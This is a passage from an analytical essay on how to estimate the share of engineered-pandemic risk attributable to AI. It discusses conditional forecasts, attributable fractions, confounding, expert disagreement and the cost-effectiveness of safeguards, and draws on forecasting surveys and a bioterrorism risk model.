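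Suppose one forecaster gave both figures, 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent if AI passes, and thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a pass. The risk if AI fails would then be about 0.17 per cent ((0.3 − 0.1 × 1.5) / 0.9), which is about 1.3 percentage points lower than if it passes. This is only an illustration, because the two medians may come from different people.

Even that gap would not be the causal effect of AI passing the test, which is how much the risk would change if someone made AI pass without changing anything else. A conditional forecast gives the risk in futures where AI passes. Futures where it passes early probably also have faster progress in general, including better tools for designing proteins, which could raise the risk even if the test result had no effect. The bias could also run the other way, since a pass might alarm governments into adopting safeguards.

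Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, warn about the same error in medicine. People who visit doctors often are more likely to have heart disease, and a careless analyst would attribute the disease to the visits. Ferguson and colleagues recommend defining attributable fractions by what would happen if someone intervened to remove a cause.

A later survey suggests that conditional forecasts may not predict how people will react once the condition is met. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the forecasts of 77 people questioned after AI had matched the virologists. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, although this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were mostly or entirely different people from the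 earlier experts, and some may not have known about the result or may have expected stronger safeguards. Still, if the earlier experts' 1.5 per cent had been a reliable guide, the later figure should have been higher.

### From a trial to a risk estimate

A randomised trial measures a causal effect, but only on the tasks in the trial. Parry and colleagues studied forecasts of the 2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it, but only about 6 per cent of all participants did. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

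Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would imply if 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median forecast of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the forecast risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive and has to avoid being caught.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. It breaks the risk into six quantities, from the number of people involved to the likely deaths. To estimate AI's effect, Righetti changes the quantities that a more capable AI would affect and assumes that nobody adds new safeguards.

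| Estimate | Yearly risk now | With more capable AI | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 85% |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 83% |

The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent uncertainty intervals. Comparing the two columns gives something closer to a causal estimate than the surveys do, because both columns are for the same world with only a few things changed. The attributable fractions are nearly equal, although the risk levels differ. Both fractions depend on the assumption that AI will reach the stated abilities, and on judgements about how much those abilities would help. They don't measure how much of today's risk comes from AI.

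### Effects in opposite directions

Many methods for dividing responsibility assume that every cause does harm. Luo and colleagues assume that neither smoking nor asbestos ever prevents a cancer, which is reasonable, but a similar assumption about AI would not be. Protective effects can appear in these calculations, as with alcohol's −2 per cent share in the heart disease figures, but they make the percentages harder to interpret.

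Suppose that the risk of a severe pandemic without AI is 2 per cent in a decade, and that AI adds 1 percentage point by helping attackers and removes 0.8 points by improving detection. The total risk is then 2.2 per cent, and the fraction attributable to AI is 0.2 / 2.2, or 9 per cent. This fraction is small because the two effects nearly cancel. If developers could block the help for attackers and keep the detection, the risk would fall from 2.2 to 1.2 per cent. Estimates are more useful when they list AI's harmful and protective uses separately, because policy can treat them differently.

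The choice of outcome can also hide benefits. If forecasters count only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, a faster vaccine that cuts deaths from 150,000 to 90,000 lowers the count by one, while a vaccine that cuts them from 10 million to 5 million doesn't change it. Measuring expected deaths would capture both benefits.

### Causes that affect each other

Luo and colleagues also assume that neither cause influences the other, but AI may well affect how strict screening is. Suppose, using the same invented probabilities, that screening is lax in 40 per cent of possible futures without AI and in 60 per cent with it, perhaps because governments in an AI race put off regulation. The average risk is then 1.4 per cent without AI and 4.4 per cent with it, so AI adds 3 percentage points. If AI did not affect screening, it would add only 2.2 points. The other 0.8 points come from AI making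 lax screening more likely.

Whether those 0.8 points should be attributed to AI depends on the decision being made. They count towards AI's share if a government is choosing whether to slow AI down, but they disappear if it guarantees strict screening anyway. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, propose dividing the total according to the order in which causes act. Ferguson and colleagues use a diagram of causes to calculate direct and indirect effects. Their example is diet, which affects stroke risk partly by changing blood pressure.

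These diagrams can't contain loops, but AI and rivalry between states may form one, because rivalry speeds up AI development and faster development deepens the rivalry. Analysts can avoid the loop by giving each factor a separate entry for every year, so that rivalry in 2027 affects AI in 2028, which affects rivalry in 2029. The resulting diagram is correct, but analysts have to guess many more numbers.

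### No cases to count

Epidemiologists estimated the risks of smoking by comparing millions of smokers with millions of non-smokers. Nobody can compare worlds with AI to worlds without it, and no AI-assisted epidemic has occurred.

Waiting for evidence wouldn't settle the matter quickly. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97 per cent if the annual risk is 0.3 per cent, and still 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after ten years without an epidemic, give the lower one a probability of only 53 per cent. One or more epidemics in that decade would raise the probability of the higher rate to about 83 per cent, but investigators would still have to find out whether AI had helped to cause them.

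### Experts who disagree

Forecasters disagree widely, which the median does not show. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference.

The way an analyst combines forecasts can matter as much as the forecasts. If five forecasters estimate a risk at 0.005, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5 per cent, the median is 0.3 per cent but the average is about 1.3 per cent. The average is the better guide to expected deaths if all five forecasts are equally credible, but the median is better if the highest is probably a mistake.

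Forecasting records might help to decide whose estimates to trust. Superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial, predicting success rates of 8 per cent without AI and 16 per cent with it, while virologists predicted 30 and 40 per cent. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters also gave lower estimates than biorisk experts for most biological catastrophes in a 2022 forecasting tournament. But the groups in the trial survey were small, and its most accurate respondents still disagreed widely about outbreaks. Superforecasters also did not foresee how soon AI would match the virologists. Forecasters have therefore overestimated how much AI helps novices in a laboratory and underestimated how quickly it improves on tests.

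Respondents disagreed less in the second survey, after they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Part of this change probably came from learning, and part may have come from respondents conforming to the group.

### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Some critics think that numbers like these make guesses look more reliable than they are. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature, or limited" in their methods. The evidence has improved since then, but the better studies measure knowledge and laboratory skill, and estimating the probability of an epidemic from those measurements still depends on judgement. Righetti points out that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. The objection to Ord's figures, that no validated method supports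 them, also applies here.

Decisions about AI depend on some estimate of the added risk, even if nobody writes it down. A company that releases a model without safeguards is acting as though the added risk is small. Writing down the inputs to a risk estimate shows where people disagree. If two analysts agree on how many people could make a pathogen but not on how many would want to, they know what to investigate next.

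A rough estimate of the added risk can sometimes be enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth the money. Righetti equates the increase in his example, 12,000 expected deaths a year, with about $100 billion. A safeguard that removed half of that increase for $100 million a year would be worth the money even if his estimate were 500 times too high. One that cost $2 billion a year would be worth the money only if the estimate were no more than 25 times too high, and expert estimates differ by more than that.

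The critics are right about more precise claims. Plass and colleagues say that attributable fractions, even when researchers have real patients to study, should serve more as "heuristics" than as "measured truths". They cite estimates of deaths from air pollution in the Nordic countries that range from 1,800 to 18,000 depending on the formula. No comparable data support a claim that AI accounts for 40 rather than 60 per cent of the risk of an engineered pandemic.
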